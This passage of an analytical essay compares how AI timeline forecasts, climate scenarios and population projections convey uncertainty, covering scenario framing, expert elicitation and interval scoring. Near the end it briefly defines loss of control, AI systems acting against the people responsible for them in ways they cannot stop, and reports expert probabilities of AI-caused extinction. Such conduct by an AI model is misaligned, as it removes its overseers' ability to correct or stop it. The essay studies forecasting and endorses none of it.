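The authors answered that month in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They listed three mistakes:

- Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027.
- Some compared the old mode with new medians, or with the new model's output when every parameter is set to its median value. That output can differ a lot from the median of the simulated dates.
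- Some credited Kokotajlo with dates that came from his co-author Eli Lifland's parameters, which the group's website showed by default.

The group also published its past medians for AGI, which allow a fair comparison.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

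Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication, but someone who read that superintelligence had slipped from 2027 to 2034 would have thought it had moved by seven. The table also shows that two main authors' medians were 11 years apart when they started writing and still three years apart when they published, which readers could not have learned from the title.

### Whose fault was it?

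The group conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. But before the January headlines, it had explained the point in a footnote and in the launch announcement, and Kokotajlo had raised it with a *New York Times* journalist. On 22 November 2025 the group had also added a paragraph to the front page explaining that 2027 was its modal year and its medians were later.

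Critics thought the misreading was predictable. One argued, in the discussion of the critique, that the date was so central to the authors' presentation of the story that a focus on it was hardly surprising. Another complaint was that no disclaimer can offset the impression made by a document that looks so precise. Some asked why the group hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030, which fell between the authors' medians. Lifland answered that a modal year is fine as long as it isn't too far out in the tail and the authors are open about it. He has also accepted that they should have made their uncertainty clearer at launch.

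In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland agreed that the scenario's title had helped to fix attention on the date, more than the group had anticipated. He still thought the overall effect was good, because many people came to believe that AGI could happen quickly. Kokotajlo wrote that he hadn't expected people to make "such a big deal of this". In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one of the authors was fairly confident that they would have picked another title if Yudkowsky had objected. One candidate had been "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

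Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, and the US vice-president seemed to refer to the story in an interview. A table of percentiles probably wouldn't have drawn as much attention, which gives some support for using named scenarios.

Lifland also explained that the group wrote two endings partly so that people wouldn't think it was more confident than it was. This worked better than the footnote. The *Guardian* and the *Independent* both reported that extinction was one possible outcome. The endings differ on whether humanity survives, but superintelligence arrives at about the same time in both, and the press got the date wrong. If the second story had been set in 2032, journalists would have had two dates to report. But that would have been a lot more work, which is also why the group didn't change the date in the first story.

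The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, also has a year in its title. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present its "Plan A" as a proposal, not a prediction, so we may soon learn whether readers heed that distinction more than they heeded the label "projection".

### How a high scenario became "business as usual"

If a report leaves out the central case, readers can still choose one, and they may choose an extreme. In 2011 climate modellers published four pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations up to 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by the end of the century. Its developers started from a revised version of A2, the storyline that O'Neill tested, and assumed 12 billion people, heavy coal use and no climate policy. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, in *The representative concentration pathways* (2011), put it at about the 90th percentile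 of the no-policy scenarios in the literature. That percentile ranks it among published scenarios, and nobody attached a probability to the pathway itself.

Many researchers, officials and journalists then treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (*Nature*, 2020). They pointed out that the pathway needs coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100. It leads to nearly 5°C of warming, while they expected about 3°C under the policies of the time.

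Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year in a reply, *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They wrote that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had been within 1% of the pathway's total, and that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. This is decent evidence about the near term but much weaker evidence about 2080, because the four pathways had hardly separated by 2020.

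Schneider had warned in the debate over the 2000 scenarios that users would make up their own probabilities, and here they did. They could easily read "no climate policy" as "what happens if we carry on", and then as "what will happen". The British AI scenarios also leave out government action, so a department could misread them in the same way.

### Do readers handle probabilities any better?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Twelve days later Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, quoted the range correctly but summed it up in the next sentence as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, even though the middle of the range was 50%. Tadepalli is an expert reader who had already written an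 explainer of the main evidence behind the update. The group had made this misreading easier by announcing in its headline that it looked like the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all". That referred to AI taking over AI research, which all the authors did think likely in 2027.

When Long and Hollmann described the Census Bureau's plan for probabilistic projections, they worried about the opposite mistake. They feared that users would trust the intervals too much because official statistics had accustomed them to survey error. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and any statistician would calculate the same margin from the same sample. An interval from a population model depends on the modeller's choices, as the two French intervals showed, but users couldn't tell that from the printed numbers.

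They had two more concerns about users:

- People will assume that an interval measures all the uncertainty, even if the forecaster could only estimate part of it.
- Very wide ranges for the distant future may make people distrust the figures for the next few years, which are much better.

Long and Hollmann also pointed out that a set of medians isn't a coherent scenario, so a user who copied a column of population medians into a model would have the same problem as someone planning for the median scores of the British set. The mix-up over the AI Futures Project's 2034 date came from a similar mistake, treating a run with median parameters as the median result.

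Laboratory experiments give more mixed results. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.

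This was the conjunction fallacy again, and adding one plausible cause had more than tripled the estimate. The people who made this error were professional forecasters, so a ministry can't assume that its officials would do better with "Take-Off".

In *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers Varying in Numeracy* (2009), Nathan Dieckmann, Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters gave members of the public forecasts of events such as terrorist attacks, each with a stated probability. Some forecasts also included a narrative of the supporting evidence. People at every level of numerical skill used the probability when there was no narrative, but when there was one, the less numerate paid more attention to it and responded less to the probability.

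This result is a problem for the compromise of attaching a probability to each scenario, because the readers who most need the percentage are the most likely to overlook it because of the story. It is less of a problem for a table of percentiles without a story, so it supports those who want to replace scenarios. However, the participants were members of the public reading short texts. A budget official who has a week to read and a colleague who knows statistics may do better.

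Readers also differ over what a bare range means. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Dieckmann, Peters and Robin Gregory found that some people think values near the middle are the most likely, while others see the distribution differently. Including a best estimate made people more likely to see the middle as most probable, and a simple graph reduced the disagreement. This suggests that the central number readers look for is useful, as long as it comes with a graph of the spread. The Census Bureau would have been wrong to publish intervals without the median.

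The best evidence for using probabilities comes from weather forecasting. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had volunteers decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who got the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who got only a predicted temperature, and they lost less trust when a forecast was inaccurate. The AI Futures Project would have wanted the same from its readers in January 2026. But the volunteers made the same kind of decision repeatedly and saw each result, whereas a minister decides once about retraining for AI and may leave office before anyone knows the outcome.

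### An experiment on officials

None of these studies compares the formats by giving the people who would use them a planning problem like their own. A government could run that test fairly cheaply.

The organisers would first need a model that simulates, say, 1,000 futures for the number of workers who need retraining by 2030. It doesn't have to be a good model of the real world, because the aim is to test the readers. Suppose the median need is 1.0 million places and the 80th percentile is 1.6 million. The organisers then write three briefings from the same simulations and assign officials to them at random:

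- Five named scenarios, each with its own number of workers and no probabilities.
- A table of percentiles with a graph and a best estimate.
- The same five scenarios, each with its probability and an interval.

Every official is told that being one place short costs four times as much as leaving one place empty, and then decides how many places to fund. The right answer is 1.6 million, the projection's 80th percentile. Anyone who funds 1.0 million has planned for the central case and ignored the rest of the range. The officials are also asked for the chance that more than 1.6 million workers will need a place, which is 20%. A few weeks later, the organisers show everyone a revised projection with a median of 1.2 million and ask whether the first one was wrong. The revision alone doesn't show that it was, and the answers would show which format better protects a forecaster from headlines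 like those Kokotajlo got.

Scenario planners could object that a test like this favours percentages, because every answer is a number. So the officials should also list the ways a proposed policy, such as the scheme to retrain office workers for junior software jobs, could fail. Graders who don't know which briefing an official read would count how many of the listed failures appear in the simulations.

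The test wouldn't need many people. About 280 officials, or 93 in each of three groups, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70% of officials choosing well, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take nearly 390 per group, which is still possible for a large civil service.

Demographers who want to replace scenarios should expect the percentile group to do best on the budget task, and scenario planners should expect the story group to find more ways for the policy to fail. The third group, which sees both formats, matters most to anyone who hopes to combine them. If its members do as well as the best group on both tasks, there is little reason to choose between the formats. But going by Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, the less numerate officials in that group will read the stories, skip the percentages and fund the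 wrong number of places.

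## Can experts supply the error distribution?

A briefing can give officials a 20% chance only if someone has already decided how uncertain the future is. Keilman and colleagues review three ways of doing this for population: fit a statistical model to past rates, measure the errors of old forecasts, or ask experts. Demographers who use the first two methods also rely on judgement, often at the step that sets the width of the range, although people who distrust expert percentages tend to prefer these methods because they start from data.

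### Where the range comes from

A time-series model describes how a rate moves from one year to the next, and a computer then continues the movement into the future. Costemalle (2020), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Population Projections for France*, uses a common form for fertility:

F(n) = L + ρ × (F(n−1) − L) + ε

Suppose a share ρ of any deviation in the total fertility rate from its long-run level carries over to the next year. Each year also adds a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.05 children. If ρ is 0.9, old shocks fade, and the standard deviation of the rate settles at 0.05/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.11. The 95% interval then levels off at about 0.45 children wide. If ρ is 1, the shocks accumulate, and after 50 years the standard deviation is 0.05 × √50, or about 0.35, which makes the interval about 1.4 children wide. A few decades of data are often not enough to tell whether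 ρ is 0.9 or 1.

In Lutz and Goldstein's collection, Keilman and Pham report that fertility in industrialised countries usually has no fixed level to return to, so long-run intervals become extremely wide unless someone steps in. Forecasters do step in:

- Lee and Tuljapurkar forced the American rate to stay between 0 and 4 children.
- Juha Alho found that time-series intervals for 50 years ahead were 15% wider than intervals based on the historical ups and downs of fertility, and used the narrower ones.
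- De Beer and Alders used what they knew about families to cut the width of their Dutch interval almost in half.

Keilman and Pham say plainly that checks of this kind "involve judgement".

Stoto's method, which takes the spread from the errors of old projections, seems to leave less room for opinion, but there are few old projections to use. The Nordic forecasts that Keilman and Pham examined go back only to 1969, too recent to measure errors 50 years ahead. For long horizons, they used "naive" forecasts instead. They supposed that someone in each past year had forecast no change in fertility, and measured how wrong that would have been. A century of data gives about 50 such comparisons over 50 years, but only two that don't overlap. Someone also has to decide whether to include the baby boom in the data. Lutz and Goldstein suggest that anyone who wants to be cautious should treat past errors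 as a minimum, and they warn against assuming that future errors will exactly repeat them.

In the expert-judgement method, experts give a low and a high value, and the forecaster assumes how much of the distribution lies between them. Lutz and Scherbov assumed 90% for Austria. Experts may also set only the long-run level or the limits, with the yearly fluctuations estimated from the data. The methods all need some expert input, but the amount varies.

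### The United Nations' method

Since 2014 the United Nations has published probabilistic projections for every country, using a Bayesian model. A Bayesian forecaster chooses a distribution before looking at the data (the prior), then updates it with the data to get the posterior. Costemalle's migration forecast for France shows how much the prior can matter. He assumed that net migration would average 80,000 a year in the long run, with a standard deviation of 10,000. Suppose the data alone gave an estimate of 70,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000. Each figure is weighted by one over its variance, so the prior counts four times as much as the data, and the posterior average is 78,000 with a standard deviation of about 9,000. In Costemalle's actual results, the median settled at 79,000.

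The UN's version, as Costemalle describes it, works in steps:

1. Each country passes through three phases of fertility: a high rate, a rapid fall to below replacement level (the rate at which each generation replaces itself), and then a slow drift back towards 2.1 children.
2. Life expectancy rises every five years by an amount that depends on how high it already is.
3. The forecasters estimate the parameters of both processes from the data, which gives a distribution of parameters and therefore a distribution of future rates.
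4. They split the rates by age and sex, and the cohort-component method does the rest.

The drift to 2.1 is an assumption, and it matters a lot over a century. In 2001, Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov gave an 85% chance that world population would stop growing before 2100. In the UN's first probabilistic results, that was unlikely. Both teams had the same history to work from, but their probabilities for a population peak were nearly opposite.

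### Two ranges for one country

The two French intervals, 25.7 and 6.9 million people wide, differ even more than those widths suggest. Both cover metropolitan France, so territory doesn't explain the gap. Keilman treats their horizons as almost equal, but Costemalle started from the 2014 population, so his interval for 2070 extends 56 years ahead, not 46. For 2050, which both teams forecast, his 80% interval is only 3.6 million wide, a seventh of the other team's. His horizon for that year was shorter, 36 years against 47, but that can't account for a factor of seven.

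We can check the narrow forecast against what Insee's demographers now consider most likely.

| | Costemalle's 95% interval for 2070 | Insee's central value, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total fertility rate | 1.63–2.26 | 1.45 |
| Women's life expectancy (years) | 91.2–92.8 | 89.5 |
| Men's life expectancy (years) | 87.4–89.4 | 86.7 |
| Net migration per year | 29,000–129,000 | 150,000 |
| Population (millions) | 66.1–77.2 | 65.9 |

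All of Insee's values are outside the interval. The population row makes Costemalle look more accurate than it should, because Insee's figure includes the overseas departments, where 2.3 million people lived in January 2026 (Insee, 2026). If their population stays the same, the central projection without them is about 63.6 million.

Insee could also be wrong, but fertility had fallen to 1.56 by 2025, according to its methods note (Insee, 2026). That is below Costemalle's interval for 2070, and his interval for 2025 must have been narrower, because it widens with time. Insee's variants failed too. In 2021 it set a low variant of 1.6 for 2030, and fertility fell below that five years early. Insee had also tested a rate of 1.5, but as a separate exercise outside its main range.

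Costemalle had tested his fertility model in the usual way, by fitting it to data from 1975–2000 and checking it against 2001–2013, when the actual rate stayed well inside the 95% interval. That period was calm, so the test couldn't show how the model would cope with a sharp fall. In the same test on death rates, the model missed a sharp change. Deaths among young adults stopped falling in the 1980s because of AIDS, and the model failed to predict their steep drop in the 1990s. Costemalle warns that his narrow intervals for life expectancy hold only if the model is right and past trends continue, but planners who see "95%" on a chart will rarely read that warning.

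The other team's much wider range for 2050 will probably contain the actual figure, but it is so wide that a pension ministry could use it to justify almost any decision.

### Authority, votes and arguments

If judgement is unavoidable, the remaining question is how to collect it. Lutz, Saariluoma and colleagues (2000), in *New Developments in the Methodology of Expert- and Argument-Based Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, criticise the usual methods, including some that demographers in their own circle had used. Neither an expert's eminence nor a majority vote makes a number true.

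Lutz and colleagues give the example of an expert who says that German women will have 1.3 children on average in 2025. Nobody can test that claim until 2025, which is too late for anyone planning schools. If the expert adds that better contraception will bring the rate down, other people can check straight away how births responded to better contraception elsewhere, and reject the number if the reason fails. Lutz and colleagues therefore want forecasters to accept only estimates that come with public arguments. They admitted that nobody, including themselves, had yet produced a population forecast this way.

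In *Toward a Systematic, Argument-Based Approach to Defining Assumptions for Population Projections*, Lutz (2009) turned the idea into a questionnaire that lists more than 100 arguments about the forces behind births, deaths and migration. Experts judge how valid each argument is and how much effect it would have. Britain's statisticians used a version for their official projections, and 17 specialists on mortality completed another.

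An invented example shows how such answers could become a distribution. Suppose an expert considers three arguments about life expectancy in 2050.

| Argument | Chance it is right | Effect if right (years) |
|---|---|---|
| New treatments keep old people alive longer | 80% | +2 |
| Obesity holds back progress | 50% | −1 |
| Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics | 20% | −2 |

The expected effect is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4, or +0.7 years. If the arguments are independent, the variance is the sum of p(1 − p) × effect², which gives a standard deviation of 1.2 years. If a new drug makes obesity rare, the forecasters can set the second argument to zero and recalculate, and the expected effect rises to +1.2 years. If the expert had given only an opinion, without the arguments behind it, the forecasters would have to ask again and rely on the expert to answer candidly.

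The list contains only arguments that someone thought of, so the calculated range leaves out the uncertainty from surprises and will tend to be too narrow. Scoring the arguments also brings back some of what Lutz and colleagues objected to, because the organisers still have to combine the scores of experts who disagree.

Agencies had no better answer. In 2005, 21 of the European Union's 25 national statistical offices answered a survey about their projections. About half said that when experts disagree, the office listens and then decides for itself. Three took a majority vote. Only one office used probabilistic methods.

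One of critics' two main worries about expert distributions is overconfidence. Lutz and colleagues themselves cite a review of forecasting research in which J. Scott Armstrong advises forecasters to widen their intervals because these are typically too narrow. This applies to statistical intervals as well as to judgement, though Armstrong suspected that judgement might be worse. In a population forecasting simulation by Sanderson, however, time-series methods often produced intervals considerably wider than the true ones.

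The other worry is herding. Experts read the same papers and attend the same meetings, so twenty of them may amount to three or four independent opinions. The long runs of errors in one direction that Stoto found illustrate this. If he had asked the forecasters of 1950 for a range and averaged their answers, the result would have been precise but would have repeated their shared error.

### What happened when 178 experts forecast migration

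A Delphi survey is meant to pool experts' judgments without the pressure of a meeting. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own. Sohst, Acostamadiedo and Tjaden (2023), in *Reducing uncertainty in Delphi surveys*, tested whether experts agree more when organisers tell them more about the future they should imagine.

The data came from a survey in late 2019 about immigration to the European Union in 2030. The organisers invited 1,656 migration specialists. Of these, 178 answered the first round and 145 the second, and the analysis covers the 110 who had at least five years of experience and knew European migration. The experts saw a graph of past migration and learned that about 2,334,000 people had arrived in 2017. They then estimated total immigration in 2030, and specific kinds such as asylum and highly skilled migration, under each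 of four scenarios. The scenarios differed in how much countries cooperated and whether poorer economies caught up with richer ones.

Sohst and colleagues measured disagreement by the coefficient of quartile variation, which is

(Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1)

where a quarter of the answers lie below Q1 and a quarter above Q3. It came to 25% for total immigration, which means that Q3 was 1.67 times Q1, for example 3.3 million against 2 million. For asylum it was 36%, and for irregular migration 43%, which makes Q3 two and a half times Q1. Sohst and colleagues had expected the opposite, because experts agree more about what drives a specific kind of migration than about the total.

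The scenarios helped a little. For irregular migration, disagreement was lowest, at 33%, when the experts imagined a world of cooperation and economic catching-up. Their confidence in their answers hardly changed with the scenario or the kind of migration. Sohst and colleagues conclude that policymakers should be careful with Delphi surveys on immigration, even large ones with specific scenarios, and suggest looking further into prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

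This is evidence against O'Neill's hope that people can judge a trend much better once they know which storyline they are in. It isn't decisive, because every expert saw the scenarios and we don't know how much they would have disagreed without them. The 43% also appears to pool answers from all four scenarios, which would count some differences between scenarios as disagreement between experts.

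A more basic problem is that the survey asked for a single number and then for a percentage of confidence in it. An expert who was "60% confident" that 2.8 million people would arrive can't have meant a 60% chance of exactly that figure, and never said how close would count as right. The spread between experts' estimates doesn't measure their error either, because all 110 could have written 2.8 million and still been far off. Agreement in 2019 would not have protected their forecasts against Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which drove millions of refugees into the EU.

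### Grading a range

Checking whether forecasters' stated ranges were good requires a score they can't exploit. The variance score can be exploited, because a forecaster who cared only about the score would claim to have no uncertainty.

Keilman also uses the interval score of Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery, which avoids this. For an interval from l to u with coverage probability 1 − α, the score is

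(u − l) + (2/α) × miss

where the miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the outcome is inside. Lower is better. For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so each unit of miss costs ten times as much as a unit of width. Take two 80% forecasts of a population, in millions.

| Forecast | Score if the outcome is 61 | Score if the outcome is 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 58 to 62 | 4 | 4 + 10 × 2 = 24 |
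| 55 to 65 | 10 | 10 |

The narrow forecast scores better if the outcome is close to its centre and much worse if it isn't. Raising the upper end of a range by a small amount always adds that amount to the penalty for width, but it reduces the penalty for missing by ten times as much when the outcome is above the range. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above the range is more than one in ten. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so forecasters do best by honestly reporting a range that leaves a 10% chance on each side, as an 80% interval is supposed to.

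### How the forecasts did

Keilman graded five probabilistic forecasts of total population against the figures for 2018. The scores below are percentages of the expected population, so countries of different sizes can be compared. UPE is the Uncertain Population of Europe project.

| Forecast | Starting year | Coverage | Interval score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Keilman and colleagues | 1996 | 80% | 56 |
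| Norway, UPE | 2003 | 80% | 51 |
| Netherlands, official | 2000 | 67% | 6 |
| Netherlands, UPE | 2003 | 80% | 5 |
| France, UPE (starting figure corrected) | 2003 | 80% | 7 |

The Dutch population left both ranges for a few years before 2011 and then came back. Norway's rose above both ranges and stayed there. Combining two of Keilman's scores shows that in 2018 Norway had about 200,000 more people than the upper end of either range. The main reason was the enlargement of the European Union, after which far more workers came from Poland and the Baltic states than expected.

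Keilman judges the UPE forecast for Norway better than the older one because its ranges were narrower. But the older forecast did better when the two are compared after 15 years, scoring 23 against 51 for UPE, though its fifteenth year was 2011, when less of the immigration had occurred.

France scored badly because the UPE team's starting population was too low, not because the team mispredicted behaviour. The team used the official 2003 figure of 59.6 million, which statisticians later revised to 60.1 million. The error was only 0.8%, but the forecast ranges for the first few years are very narrow, so the true population was outside them from the beginning. Keilman also used the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which divides the squared error by the forecaster's stated variance. France's score for 2005 was 49.6, and it would have been 5.2 with the revised starting figure. Keilman recommends treating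 the starting population as uncertain too, at least in countries without a population register.

Even the outcome used to check a forecast can be uncertain. Dutch figures for net migration from 2003 to 2009 add up to 214,000 people, or to 17,000 once statisticians correct for errors in the register, so a forecast could be right by one figure and wrong by the other.

Genuine tests like these are rare, and Keilman knew of none before his own. The UN's method passed an easier one. Raftery and colleagues fitted their model to data from 1950–1990 and compared its intervals with the actual populations of 159 countries up to 2010. The 80% and 95% intervals contained close to 80% and 95% of the outcomes. Keilman objects that neighbouring countries share surprises, so the 159 countries amount to far fewer than 159 independent tests. If the errors of Africa's 56 countries had a correlation of 0.3,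 their average would be about as informative as that of three independent countries (56 divided by 1 + 55 × 0.3).

Alho and Keilman's *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts* examines the errors in a forecast for Norway covering 2003 to 2023. They inferred the forecast's implied births, deaths and migration from changes in the size of particular age groups, and scored each separately. The migration forecasts were systematically the least accurate. At 20 years, the distributions for deaths at ages 80 and over were less accurate than those for births, while those for deaths below age 75 were more accurate. Beyond 20 years, the forecasts of births appeared to deteriorate much faster than those of deaths. Alho and Keilman also found quality problems in the official population data.

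New Zealand's statistical office has published probabilistic projections since 2012, each based on 2,000 simulations, and has checked some of them. However, *Evaluation of the accuracy of Stats NZ population estimates and projections, 1996–2018* (Salzano, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) assesses the medians but not the intervals.

| Projection | Year checked | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Starting in 2011 | 2016 | −3.2% |
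| Starting in 2014 | 2018 | −3.2% |
| Starting in 2016 | 2018 | −0.3% |

Salzano and colleagues report that growth in this period exceeded the upper percentiles of every set of projections except the one starting in 2016. They call the ranges "arguably too narrow", mainly because of migration. The 2011 forecasters had assumed 19,900 net arrivals over five years, and the actual figure was 137,300. The census count behind the 2014 projection was probably also too low, as in the French case. Two of the three sets missed, but both misses came from the same wave of immigration, so they are closer to one piece of evidence against the method than two.

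The office did learn from it. In the 2016 projection, its forecasters gave long-run net migration a 50% chance of being between −1,300 and 31,300 in any year. For a normal distribution, that implies a standard deviation of about 24,000, close to the 24,700 observed over the 17 years to 2018. A forecaster with access to the old migration figures could have found a similar spread without asking any experts.

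### What would show that experts do better

None of these results compares experts' distributions with the low and high variants they are meant to replace. Norway's forecasts relied heavily on past data and Austria's on experts' ranges, and both failed to predict immigration. A fair comparison would need experts' distributions and low and high variants for the same quantities, made on the same day.

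An agency could run such a comparison alongside its normal work. In the year it sets its variants, it would also ask experts for the 10th and 90th percentiles of fertility, life expectancy, migration and the old-age dependency ratio five and ten years ahead, with their reasons. To score its variants, the agency would have to give them a coverage probability. The fairest figure is the share of past outcomes that fell within its low-to-high ranges. If that share was 60%, the agency should treat the new ranges as 60% intervals and compare them with the experts' 60% intervals.

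The comparison should include a third method, a range calculated mechanically from the errors of no-change forecasts. If the experts do better than the variants but worse than this range, the agency has a reason to publish probabilities but not to convene a panel.

The experts would then need a clearly better average interval score over enough outcomes. About 30 independent outcomes would give an 80% chance of detecting that intervals meant to contain the truth 80% of the time do so only 60% of the time. One country can't supply 30, because its fertility forecasts for 2031 and 2036 will largely share the same error. Nor can a few neighbouring countries that receive the same migrants. A joint exercise by statistical offices on several continents might collect enough outcomes in ten or fifteen years.

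Organisers could speed this up by also asking the experts about things that are already known or will be within months, such as last year's births in a country they don't study. Roger Cooke's "classical model" of elicitation does this, and gives more weight to experts whose ranges prove reliable. Good answers wouldn't prove that an expert can forecast 30 years ahead, but someone whose 80% ranges contain the truth only half the time on easy questions shouldn't set the width of a pension forecast.

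## Does AI have what population forecasts rest on?

Cooke's calibration questions work for population because birth records supply answers to check forecasters against. AI forecasters have much less to practise on. Demographers can also rely on an equation linking population to births, deaths and migration, and many of the people in their forecasts are already alive. Population changes slowly, its definitions are agreed, and there are decades of old forecasts to learn from. AI forecasters have equivalents of these for some quantities but not for others.

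The equation is true by definition, so a demographer can be wrong about births, deaths or migration but not about how they combine. Hardware has a similar equation, since next year's chips are this year's chips plus new ones minus those that companies retire, but capability has none. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which runs on "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. According to a note in the update, nobody can define this quantity without first choosing a test of capability, and the idea that one number determines capability looks increasingly doubtful.

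Nearly everyone who will be over 65 in 2040 is already in the population register. The closest equivalent in AI is a data centre under construction, from which a forecaster can infer something about the next two or three years.

AI also changes much faster than a population. METR, which measures task lengths, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an index of many tests until October 2025, and about 29 a year since.

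AI forecasters have few old forecasts to learn from. Stoto could compare projections from 1950 with a census 25 years later, but METR published its first trend in task length in March 2025, and the AI Futures Project first graded its own scenario in February 2026.

Definitions keep changing too. In April 2025 the group was forecasting a "superhuman coder". By December it had moved to an "Automated Coder", defined as the point when a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In November 2026 it focused on a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Until August 2026 the group hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI progress. It now bases them on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

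### From chips to loss of control

Computing power is the AI quantity most like a population. Companies have to order chips, find electricity and build data centers well before they can train models, so a forecaster can already count much of next year's computing power.

The length of task that AI can complete also has a usable record. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) put its doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Soon afterwards, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) measured a doubling time of about 135 days, or 4.4 months, for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

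Nobody knows what length of task would mean that AI can replace programmers, though. Lifland guessed a task length of ten years, with an 80% interval of one month to 1,200 years. If task length doubles every 4.5 months, AI would take more than five years to get from one end of that interval to the other. So even a good forecast of task length gives a very vague forecast of when AI can replace programmers.

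Revenue is easy to count, and surveys can track how many people use AI at work. Revenue forecasts have, if anything, been too low. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year, but the AI Futures Project assumed growth of five to seven times a year because it expected a slowdown. When the project graded *AI 2027*, revenue was at 80% of the predicted pace, while coding speed-up was at 17%. One of the project's authors later said in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had overtaken the scenario.

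Even the present value of that speed-up is in dispute. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, asked in April 2026, gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo's median is 2. He assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. We can put the different starting values into his formula, which is

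months = 5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

where u is the speed-up in August 2026.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

A 0.8% error in the starting population was enough to make the early years of a French forecast inaccurate. For AI, the starting values differ almost fourfold and the dates by two and a half years, even before counting disagreements about the future.

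Loss of control means AI systems acting against the people responsible for them in a way those people can't stop. There is no data series to extrapolate and there are no past forecasts to score, so any probability has to come from people's judgement. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) still described the first comprehensive assessments of this risk as something the organisation aimed to produce.

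### What happened when experts tried

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions about politics and economics, and 80 specialists on AI, nuclear war, biology and other sources of risk. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams, where they read one another's arguments, earned rewards for making persuasive ones and could change their forecasts.

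The two groups hardly converged. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.1% and 12%. The institute later brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics for a longer exchange. The worried group finished near 20% and the sceptics near 0.1%.

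By 2025 the institute could check some of the near-term forecasts. These are the probabilities each group had given to the results AI actually achieved.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
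| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a joint probability 65 times higher for the specialists. That would be strong evidence for listening to them if the four outcomes were independent, but all four came from the same burst of progress, which surprised the specialists too. The outcomes are therefore closer to one surprise than four, just as population changes in neighbouring countries are linked when they receive the same migrants.

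The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their views about extinction. The near-term results therefore didn't help policymakers decide which group to believe about extinction.

It also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks more than 300 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists for new forecasts over three years. In the first results, published in November 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist about 18% of American working hours in 2030. The panel also received descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and gave about a 23% chance that the rapid one would best match the world at the end of 2030. Asking which description fits best avoids the problem of overlapping scenarios, because only one can be the best match. The panel will be most useful later, when repeated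 answers from the same people make it possible to check how their forecasts change.

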